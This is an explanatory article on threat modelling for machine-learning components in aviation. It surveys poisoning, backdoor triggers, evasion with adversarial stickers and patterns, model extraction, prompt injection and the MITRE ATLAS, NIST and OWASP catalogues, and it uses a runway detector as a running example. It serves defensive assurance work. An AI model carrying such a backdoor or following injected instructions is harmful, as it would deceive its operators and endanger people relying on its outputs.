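# Adversarial threat modelling for machine-learning systems in safety-critical domains

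## Attacks on machine learning, and what safety engineers mean by assurance

An adversarial threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, through which interfaces, how, and with what consequences. Machine-learning systems can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot, because their behaviour comes from data as well as code. In aircraft, cars and medical devices, a wrong output can injure people, so the threat model has to show how an attack on the learned model could lead to physical harm.

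That connection joins two fields that have mostly worked apart. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, surveyed the obstacles to approving learned components in aircraft, trains and cars, and put cybersecurity outside their scope. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and put failures that occur without an attacker outside theirs. (NIST (2026) has since released a draft edition that concentrates on AI agents; the 2025 edition covers predictive models such as image classifiers in detail.)

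### How a supervised model comes into service

In supervised learning, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, called a label. For a camera that helps an aircraft land, the input might be an image of the approach and the label the runway's position in it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In symbols, given pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), developers look for parameters θ that bring the function h_θ as close as possible to the unknown function linking inputs to right answers. They can measure closeness only on the examples they have. The model may behave oddly on other inputs, and much of the research on attacks consists of finding out which ones.

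*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how machine-learning systems for aircraft could be certified. Developers build the model with a training set and a validation set. A separate quality team verifies the finished model on a test set that the developers never see. The model does not keep learning in service, because any change would leave it unverified. To update it, developers add images on which the model failed, correct labels and discard data from an outdated sensor. They then train a new version, and the cycle of training and verification repeats.

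### Attacks at each stage

*Poisoning* corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which even an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker supplies only the samples, and someone else labels them. Crude poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and developers usually notice because its test scores fall sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the output on only a few chosen inputs, so the average score may hardly change.

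A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that makes a model give an output of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a particular trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Wenger and colleagues later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A held-back test set guards against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it is a weak defence against backdoors, because a backdoored model can pass unless the test images contain the trigger.

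*Evasion* happens after deployment and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker alters the input so that the model gives a wrong output, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The change to an image can be too small for a person to see, or it can be visible but look harmless. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A threat model limited to mathematically skilled attackers would leave out these attacks.

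Someone who can query a deployed model can learn from its answers. *Model extraction* recovers information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters. *Privacy attacks* recover information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. A privacy attack on a medical device may harm patients without affecting anyone's treatment. Extraction affects safety more directly, because an attack prepared against one model often works against another. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email filter by training a model to imitate it and applying what they learned to the real one. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case.

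Updating a model gives attackers another chance to interfere with its training. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in the signals. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

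Security engineers sort attackers' goals into three types. An attack on *integrity* produces wrong outputs that suit the attacker, as when a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An attack on *availability* stops people from using the system. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter by training it on spam full of words from legitimate mail, until it blocked too much legitimate mail to be useful. An attack on *confidentiality* extracts secrets, such as whether a patient's record was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as "privacy". All three types can threaten safety. A collision warning that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one, and an attacker can use a stolen model to rehearse an evasion attack.

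Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, as an employee of the supplier might, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A *black-box* attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still fool a classifier with recent methods, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, and might have read a paper describing the model's architecture without having its parameters. Analysts study the white-box case even where they doubt that such an attacker exists, because it is the worst case.

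Access means the things an attacker can touch:

- the training data, for a contributor to a public image collection;
- the labels, for a worker at a labelling contractor;
- the parameters, for the supplier of a pre-trained model;
- the source code, for a maintainer of an open-source library;
- the inputs in service, for a person with a printed sign beside a road;
- queries, for any customer of a model that runs as a cloud service.

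An attacker may have extensive access to a system but little knowledge of it, or the reverse. Some attacks require access at two points. For example, an attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data needs access first to the training set and later to the camera's field of view.

### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and risk

Safety and security engineers use the words threat, vulnerability, hazard and risk differently in everyday speech, which causes much confusion. A *threat* is a possible attack together with someone who might carry it out. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the attack exploits. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to injury or loss, whatever its cause. *Risk* combines how exposed the system is to an event with how bad the outcome would be.

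In the landing camera example, the threat is a person willing to lay out a pattern near an airfield. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to mistake that pattern for runway markings, and the hazard is an aircraft descending towards the wrong strip of ground on guidance that its crew trusts. Low sun on a wet taxiway might produce the same hazard without an attacker. So a security team can use the list of hazards that the safety engineers will already have. Every attack worth analysing should lead to a hazard on that list or show that the list is incomplete.

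### Severity, probability and development assurance

In aviation that list comes from a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems must do, work out what would happen if each function failed or gave wrong results, and classify those effects by severity. The severity class determines a tolerable probability and, with some allowance for the system's architecture, a development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour developers must apply. The figures below for large aeroplanes come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The DAL letters follow the usual pairing with severity classes, which the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) also gives for the primary systems of commuter aircraft.

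| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
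| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The last figure, one in a billion, has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents together. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them:

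10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for light aircraft. For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, the FAA started from one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, again attributed a tenth to systems, and divided that by an assumed ten catastrophic conditions to get 10⁻⁶ per hour for each. The tolerable probabilities in both cases are derived from accident rates.

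Engineers achieve such low failure probabilities mostly through redundancy. If each of two channels has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight about once in ten billion flights. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

Mistakes in development need different treatment. A wrong requirement is present in every aircraft of the type from the start, so a failure rate does not describe it well, and a complex system has too many states to test exhaustively. The development assurance level (DAL) therefore sets how much planning, review and verification developers must do, rather than a probability. The required work increases with severity, and at level A developers must do the most to show that they have found and corrected their errors.

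Durand and colleagues give an illustrative assessment for an aircraft that lands by camera. They classify failure to detect the runway as major, with design assurance level (DAL) C and a tolerable probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, and a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic, with DAL A and 10⁻⁹. They explain that learned components fit this scheme badly because conventional software assurance traces each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and nobody can trace a requirement to one parameter among millions.

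### Why these probabilities do not describe an attacker

Tolerable probabilities and DALs together cover random failures and honest mistakes. The FAA applies its probability figures only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Its analysis counts lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires as external events but excludes sabotage. This exclusion is reasonable because the calculations assume that nobody deliberately chooses the input, the moment and the weakest point, as an attacker does.

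Durand and colleagues estimate how often a model will fail by sampling the conditions in which the aircraft will operate and weighting rare cases by how often they occur. This is the right calculation for weather and lighting, but it gives almost no weight to adversarial images, because they almost never occur naturally. A person who can put the right pattern in front of the camera can make one appear on every approach. Durand and colleagues think such interference is unlikely at an airport. They may well be right, but their judgement depends on who would want to do it and how hard the airfield is to reach, neither of which can be estimated from test images.

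An attacker's choice of timing causes a similar problem. An analyst can multiply the probability of a failure by the probability of the bad weather that would make it dangerous only if the two are independent, and they are not independent if an attacker waits for fog before causing the failure.

Attacks may weaken redundancy more than any other safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and that some perturbations work across very different network designs. Two networks that cross-check each other could therefore fail independently in ordinary service but together under attack. In that case, multiplying their failure probabilities to get one in ten billion would no longer be valid.

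For common crimes, analysts can to some extent count attacks as they count engine failures. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. No comparable record exists for attacks on a landing camera, and a count would soon be out of date, because one published technique can make a difficult attack easy. CANSO's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023), written for air traffic service providers, reports that some industries have begun to replace probability with an assessment of the threat. The FAA (2024) has proposed separate rules under which manufacturers would identify, assess and mitigate deliberate electronic interference that could endanger an aircraft.

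Much of safety engineering still applies when an attacker causes the failure. The hazard classes stay the same because severity does not depend on motive. Engineers can also apply the rule against catastrophic single failures by assuming that an attacker controls the model's output and asking whether anything else would prevent the crash. Failure probabilities have no ready substitute, but there is a precedent for working without them. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight-crew errors, so it relies on expert review and simulator trials to judge whether crews will respond correctly.

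### What a threat model contains

A usable threat model first describes the system, its intended use and its surroundings, including what the analysts assume about suppliers, airports or maintenance staff. It then lists the assets and the actors who might attack them, with those actors' goals, knowledge and access. ASTM, a standards body, counts functions, data and interfaces as assets, as well as equipment. The analysts use this information to build attack scenarios, each a sequence of steps against this particular system that ends in a stated effect on safety. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, includes similar steps and adds an evaluation of the level of threat that remains after existing protections are considered. Designers use the result to choose safeguards, and testers use it to decide which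 attacks to try. Safety engineers check its consequences against their hazard assessment, and regulators read it as evidence. The team that maintains the machine-learning model has to revise the threat model whenever the data, the machine-learning model or the known attacks change.

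## How MITRE ATLAS is organised and how to read an entry

Analysts look up known attacks in attack catalogues, which are organised public collections of attack methods. One of the main catalogues for machine learning is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In an introductory leaflet, MITRE (2023) said that ATLAS is based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations, many of them by red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and listed threat assessment among its uses.

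### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE launched it under its current name, with a public website, in June 2021. In the table below, the first row comes from the launch note, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), and the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The third comes mostly from the data file MITRE released in July 2026 (MITRE, 2026).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
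|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 2026.07 (July 2026) | 16 | 101 | 77 | About 37 | About 57 |

Two figures in the last row are approximate. The mitigation identifiers run from M0000 to M0036. The number of case studies comes from EC-Council, a training company that does not name the release it counted.

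The number of tactics in ATLAS has barely changed since 2021. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 version from ATT&CK, and 14 in the July 2026 release have an ATT&CK counterpart. ATLAS has grown almost entirely by adding methods and examples.

MITRE used to number its ATLAS releases and now names them by month. Release 2026.05 had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), the same total as in July, but on 31 July MITRE revised the entry on training-data poisoning and added a sub-technique and a mitigation. MITRE also renames entries. In September 2025, it changed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A threat model should therefore cite each entry by its identifier and state which release the analysts used. Otherwise, a reviewer two years later may read different text from what the analysts relied on.

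### The parts of the catalogue

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file with the same content. The top level is the *matrix*, a chart with one column for each *tactic*. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. The table lists the tactics in matrix order, each with one technique that serves it.

| | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Example technique |
|---|---|---|---|
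| 1 | Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Active Scanning |
| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | Acquire Infrastructure |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the system | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model, directly or through its surroundings | AI Model Inference API Access |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code | User Execution |
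| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold | Training Data Poisoning |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Evade AI Model |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| 10 | Discovery | Explore the system from inside | Discover AI Artifacts |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | Phishing |
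| 12 | Collection | Gather data and models worth taking | Data from AI Services |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on this particular model | Craft Adversarial Data |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with captured systems | Reverse Shell |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Carry off data or models | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| 16 | Impact | Disrupt, corrupt or destroy | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |

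ATLAS lists its stages in the order of a typical break-in to a company's network, but attackers can skip stages. For example, someone who lays a printed pattern beside a runway doesn't need a stolen password or a connection to the aircraft.

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart in ATT&CK, and they matter most for learned systems. MITRE defines model access broadly, from complete knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its sensors collect data. By that definition, a person who can put an object in view of a landing camera has some access to the model. Staging includes training a substitute model to rehearse on. Attackers can do some of this offline, where the defender cannot notice it.

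A *technique* is a general method of achieving a tactic, and a *sub-technique* is a more specific version of it. For example, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has six sub-techniques, which cover hardware, software, data, models, stores of packaged software, and tools for AI agents. The identifier for the data sub-technique is AML.T0010.002. A technique can serve several tactics. Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) comes under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence, so adding up the techniques in each tactic's column counts some of them more than once.

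*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. Each mitigation has a category (policy, AI engineering or conventional cybersecurity) and a list of the phases of development and operation in which it applies, which helps a team see who should do the work. Deepfake Detection, for example, applies during model engineering, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

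ATLAS also records which mitigations apply to which techniques. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) turns these links into rules that a computer can check. If T is the set of techniques and M the set of mitigations, the links form a relation R ⊆ T × M, in which a pair (t, m) means that mitigation m applies to technique t. For each technique, the framework divides the mitigations into core and optional ones and works out from the system's evidence how feasible the attack remains. ATLAS describes mitigations without naming particular technologies, so someone must also specify what evidence would show that a mitigation is in place. For example, two teams could both write "adversarial input detection" in a safety file, one with a detector tested on thousands of altered images and the other with a simple brightness check.

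*Case studies* describe particular attacks. Each gives the attacker, the target, the date and a summary, followed by a *procedure* that lists the attacker's steps and links them to tactics and techniques. Each also has a type, either "incident" or "exercise". Of the first 37, 26 are exercises and 11 are incidents. An incident need not involve a criminal. In one of the 11, security researchers got into a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

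### An evasion entry: Evade AI Model

An analyst working on a camera system would probably look first at Evade AI Model (AML.T0015). MITRE describes two methods. An attacker can alter data so that a model fails to recognise what it contains, or use deepfakes to fool a model that expects genuine data. MITRE's examples are malware detectors, network scanners and face-recognition logins, all from computer security, but the first method also includes painting a pattern that a landing camera mistakes for a runway.

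The *platforms* field shows which kinds of system a technique applies to. Its possible values are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and "enterprise", meaning an organisation's ordinary computing. The entry for Evade AI Model lists only predictive AI. A team whose product is an image classifier can conveniently filter techniques by this field.

The *maturity* field reads "Realized", the highest of three grades, which means an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. The dates show that MITRE created the entry in May 2021 and last changed it in May 2026. Some entries also link to an equivalent in ATT&CK. This one doesn't, so a team that worked only from ATT&CK might never consider the technique.

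PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS data, lists three tactics for this technique: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Defense Evasion is easy to confuse with evasion in the machine-learning sense, but MITRE uses it for attackers who want to get past AI-based security software, such as a malware detector. A landing camera is not security software, so the relevant tactic is Impact. The name also complicates work for teams that use both catalogues, because MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how ATT&CK split its own Defense Evasion tactic in April, while the July release of ATLAS kept the old name and link.

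PromptRiskDB also shows a linked mitigation, Adversarial Input Detection. MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences called D3FEND. Its page for this technique, *Evade AI Model*, repeats the definition but does not yet link it to anything that suggests a countermeasure.

The entry covers only the moment when the model gives a wrong answer, and other entries cover the preparation. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers making the altered input. Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) covers acquiring objects such as stickers with adversarial patterns, or laser pointers to disrupt a sensor. An analyst may need three or four entries to describe one person with one printed pattern, and will still have to add the runway, the descent and the crew, which none of the entries include.

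### A poisoning entry: Training Data Poisoning

Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020, has the same fields. MITRE's description covers adding, removing or changing samples, altering labels, and interfering with how data or feedback is collected. The possible results range from a general loss of accuracy to a backdoor. The platforms are predictive, generative and agentic AI, and the maturity is again "Realized".

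The only tactic is Persistence. In a conventional break-in, persistence means keeping access after a restart or a change of password. Here the attacker's work persists in the trained model, and MITRE points out that the bad behaviour can remain after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. A safety engineer therefore cannot repair a model by deleting the corrupted dataset it was trained on.

MITRE describes two routes: an attacker can get into the training pipeline and change the data there, or poison a dataset that the victim later obtains from someone else. For the second route, the entry refers to AI Supply Chain Compromise, whose data sub-technique includes tampering with labels from an outside labelling company. The two routes need different controls, because access restrictions and logs protect a company's own pipeline but do little about images that arrive already corrupted.

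Several other entries cover poisoning in the broad sense, which includes corrupting a model directly. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers changes to a model's weights (its parameters). Publishing poisoned datasets for others to find has its own entry under Resource Development. An analyst who read only AML.T0020 could miss a supplier who delivers clean data but a corrupted pre-trained model.

### A case study, step by step

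Case study AML.CS0017 is about ID.me, the identity service whose figures on attempts to fool its face checks came up earlier. Its type is "incident", the attacker is "one individual", and the target is the California department that pays unemployment benefits. The summary is detailed enough to follow in order:

1. The man collected the personal details of several real people.
2. He obtained fake driving licences that combined those details with photographs of himself in various wigs. This fits Resource Development.
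3. He opened accounts with ID.me, which checks an applicant's details and compares the photograph on the licence with a selfie.
4. For each selfie he put on the wig from the matching licence, and ID.me accepted the identity. This is the evasion step, and it gave him access to the benefits system.
5. He filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021, had payments sent to addresses he could reach, and withdrew at least $3.4 million from cash machines. This is the impact.

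The department and ID.me eventually noticed the fraud and reported it. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

The face comparison may have worked correctly, since the licence and the selfie did show the same man. The rest of the process failed by accepting a forged licence as genuine. A test of the face-matching model on its own could therefore have given excellent results. Procedures are useful to safety analysts because they show where in a system an attack succeeded.

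An evasion technique can also succeed against one model while the attack as a whole fails. In AML.CS0032, the case behind Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing examples, attackers altered company logos and fooled the model meant to detect imitations of well-known brands. The detector's other models, which checked for signs such as password forms, flagged the pages anyway. An independent check on an aircraft's landing camera could stop an attack in the same way, provided that the pattern that fools the camera does not also fool the check.

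### What the maturity grades allow an analyst to conclude

MITRE added the maturity field in version 5.0.0. It has three grades, which differ in the kind of evidence behind a technique:

- *Feasible* means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. An analyst can no longer dismiss it as impossible, but does not know whether it would survive real lighting, distances and hardware.
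- *Demonstrated* means that a red team or a similar demonstration has made it work on a realistic system. Someone has overcome the practical obstacles at least once, and the analyst should ask whether the system under review has the same weakness.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. At least one person had both the motive and the means. How often this happens, and whether anyone would do it to an aircraft, remain open.

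The grades reflect the evidence that MITRE has on file, not how hard a technique is, and it would be a mistake to convert them into probabilities. Anyone with a web browser can read a company's technical blog to learn how it uses AI, but this technique is graded only "Feasible", presumably because no one has documented a case in which it mattered.

A technique's grade can also hide differences between its sub-techniques. Manipulate AI Model is "Realized", but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that grade. Embed Malware uses a model file to carry malicious code, which is a conventional computer-security problem. Poison AI Model, which would worry a safety engineer more, is "Demonstrated". Similarly, Evade AI Model is "Realized", while Physical Countermeasures, which includes adversarial patterns on stickers, is "Demonstrated". For a landing camera, the Physical Countermeasures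 grade is more informative.

A low grade is a weak reason to drop an attack from the analysis when its effect could be catastrophic. ATLAS grades compromise of the hardware supply chain as only "Feasible", but a team might still examine it for a DAL A function while setting it aside for a cabin entertainment system.

### How entries get into ATLAS

People outside MITRE can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. When someone uploads a case study, the website checks the file against a template for missing or badly formed entries, as described in MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021). This check cannot establish that the attack happened as described, so MITRE and the people it works with have to verify that themselves.

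Companies may be reluctant to publish their own security failures. In September 2024 MITRE opened a second channel, AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports. Colter and colleagues compare it to ASIAS, MITRE's programme for sharing aviation safety information. Airlines already have experience sharing reports this way, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to see aviation cases in ATLAS.

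Much of ATLAS's recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They name 16 contributing companies for the phase that ended in April 2026. Five are banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, and several others, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products. HCA Healthcare runs hospitals and Siemens makes industrial equipment, but the list includes no aircraft or car manufacturer. Contributors report what they see, which probably explains some of the catalogue's emphasis on fraud, malware and office software.

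The project also made releases of the catalogue monthly and let users of the website filter the matrix by maturity. They can also use a *knowledge graph* to explore the links between entries, for example to find which mitigations apply to a group of techniques. Cunningham and Dotter described plans for an AI agent that would answer questions from this graph, and MITRE has since put an ATLAS Agent in its public code repository. Teams can use an older tool, the ATLAS Navigator, to view and annotate the matrix, for instance by marking the techniques they have already considered. Colter and colleagues combined the ATLAS and ATT&CK data so that analysts could view both in the Navigator at once. MITRE also provides the ATLAS data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information that other security software can read.

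Even monthly releases can be too slow after a serious incident, so Secure AI helped MITRE develop *rapid response reports*. One example is the investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can make decisions and act without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped several incidents to ATLAS and drew the sequence of steps in each. The team then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers depend on. Blocking a technique that several attacks need may protect a system better than blocking one that attackers can easily replace.

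The OpenClaw project's threat model, organised by ATLAS tactic, is a good example of what a team has to add to the catalogue. For each threat, OpenClaw's *Defense evasion* gives the ATLAS technique, the route of attack, the affected components, the existing mitigations, the remaining risk and a recommendation. Apart from the technique and its description, which could have come from ATLAS, all of this required knowledge of the software.

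### Recent additions: language models and agents

Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed partly with Zenity, an AI-agent security company. All 15 concern language models, agents or the services around them. They include corrupting an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and stealing passwords from the documents that a language model can search. The 2026 additions continue this focus and include malicious tools for agents and, in July, tampering with the templates that assemble a language model's instructions. Two mitigations from November 2025 separate an agent's components and check the data that passes between them.

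The entries that matter most for a landing camera are older. MITRE created Evade AI Model, Training Data Poisoning, Manipulate AI Model and AI Supply Chain Compromise on the same day in May 2021 and has revised all of them since. Physical Countermeasures, from March 2025, is one of the few newer entries that are obviously relevant to cameras and other sensors.

A team with a purely predictive model might therefore filter out everything about agents, which is reasonable for the equipment on the aircraft but risky for the office where developers build it. In its description of Lateral Movement, MITRE warns that intruders may target model stores and training pipelines, and that agents often have wider permissions than ordinary user accounts. If developers let a coding agent edit the scripts that prepare their training images, an attacker who gains control of the agent could poison the landing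 model without access to an aircraft.

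## Choosing other catalogues and a method to go with them

ATLAS lists attacks but gives no procedure for working out which apply to a particular aircraft. *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) divides threat modelling into *modelling*, in which analysts describe the system abstractly, and *enumeration*, in which they go through that description and list the threats to the system, usually with the help of a taxonomy. A catalogue helps only with enumeration. A method sets out what to draw, what to ask about each part of the drawing, and when to stop. Without one, a team tends to pick the attacks it has already heard of. The team still needs a catalogue, because otherwise it may ask sensible questions about a training set without knowing that clean-label poisoning exists.

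A runway detector is a simple component for comparing the options. A camera sends it an image, and a trained model marks the runway's edges. A guidance computer turns those marks into a steering cue on the pilot's display. Technicians load new versions of the model from a laptop during maintenance.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the kind of system and learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The right-hand column below gives the classification for a backdoor in the runway detector.

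| Dimension | Main values | A backdoor in the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| System and learning method | Predictive or generative; supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement, federated and others | Predictive, supervised |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Planted in training, triggered in deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity or privacy, plus misuse for generative models | Integrity |
| Capability | Control of training data, labels, model, source code or inputs; ability to send queries | Control of some training images and of something the camera will see |
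| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Possibly very little |

The learning method affects who can interfere with the model. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, so any participant can send a corrupt update. If several airlines trained a runway detector this way, each would have to consider the others' security as well as its own.

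The most useful part of the taxonomy for an analyst is the link between capabilities and attacks, because they can start with what an outsider could reach and look up the attacks that this access permits. Control of the source code, for example, is another way to plant a backdoor, particularly if the developer has outsourced training. Query access alone is enough for an *energy-latency attack*, which uses inputs that make a model consume more energy or take longer to answer. A team that considered only wrong answers could miss this attack.

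A threat model should quote the identifier for each class of attack, because the names are ambiguous. "Model poisoning", for example, has three identifiers, for attacks on availability (NISTAML.011), on integrity (NISTAML.026) and through the supply chain (NISTAML.051). In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index in Vassilev and colleagues' report begins, so analysts should check the correction before copying from that page.

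Vassilev and colleagues do not claim to be exhaustive, and they count more than 11,000 papers on the subject since 2021. They leave attacks on the computers that run a model to conventional security taxonomies. If someone steals the maintenance laptop and uses it to load a corrupted model, the taxonomy's supply-chain and model-poisoning classes cover the corrupted model, but no class covers the theft or the loading.

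### What the November 2026 draft changes

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, for comment until 18 December. The draft leaves the NIST AI 100-2 series to become Special Publication 2400-102, and it uses "SI" where earlier editions used "AI".

NIST expands SI as "Super Intelligence", which could make readers think the draft concerns only systems more capable than people. The abstract is almost identical to that of the 2025 edition except for one replaced abbreviation, so this looks like a change of label. NIST has made the same change in *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026), a topic page that uses the term for NIST's research, testing and standards work in general.

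The draft's focus on agents matters more than the label, and it has a separate index of attacks on them. The 2025 edition is still the better one to cite for the runway detector, because it is final and has an index for predictive models. The draft is more relevant to any AI agents that the developers use to write code or prepare data. A team that cites the draft should recheck those citations when NIST publishes the final version.

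### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes short lists of serious security problems for software developers. Its 2023 *Machine Learning Security Top 10* covers input manipulation, data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data), membership inference, model theft, supply-chain attacks, transfer-learning attacks, model skewing, output integrity attacks and model poisoning. Kumar and colleagues note that OWASP also provides advice on mitigation and metrics for risk factors.

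Most of these have close equivalents in the NIST taxonomy. The *output integrity attack* is a useful addition because the attacker changes the model's output on its way to whatever uses it, without touching the model. In the runway detector, this attack would target the link between the model and the guidance computer. A team focused on the neural network could easily overlook this link, and making the network more robust would not protect it.

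OWASP has a separate list for applications built on large language models. In August 2026 Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection still came first in the latest version. In this attack, someone writes text that makes a language model follow their instructions. Kumar and colleagues explain that it is harder to prevent than older injection attacks on databases because the instructions and the data are both ordinary language. Going by Coker's headline, incidents have been limited, so the ranking is a poor guide to how many attacks have occurred.

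The runway detector reads no text, so prompt injection does not affect it directly. It could directly affect a language model that summarises maintenance records for the technicians. Ten entries are enough for a first conversation with a supplier or a quick check of a finished analysis, but a team could address all ten and still have a dangerous system.

### ATT&CK and the systems around the model

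MITRE's ATT&CK covers much of what the machine-learning lists leave out. It has separate matrices for enterprise computing, mobile devices and industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines. In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The industrial matrix has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques. MITRE first added sub-techniques to the industrial matrix in April 2026.

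For the runway detector, the enterprise matrix covers the developers' network, the servers that hold the training images and the maintenance laptop.

The industrial matrix is closer to safety engineering. Two of its tactics, Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control, cover attackers who disable alarms and protective equipment or disrupt a physical process. The matrix has also long included Manipulation of View, in which operators see false information about the plant. A pilot who follows a false steering cue is in a similar position. However, the evidence behind the matrix comes from 14 groups of attackers and ten campaigns against industrial systems. A plant operator can often shut the process down when something looks wrong, but a crew on final approach has to keep flying. Analysts can partly address these differences by using an attack matrix designed for aviation.

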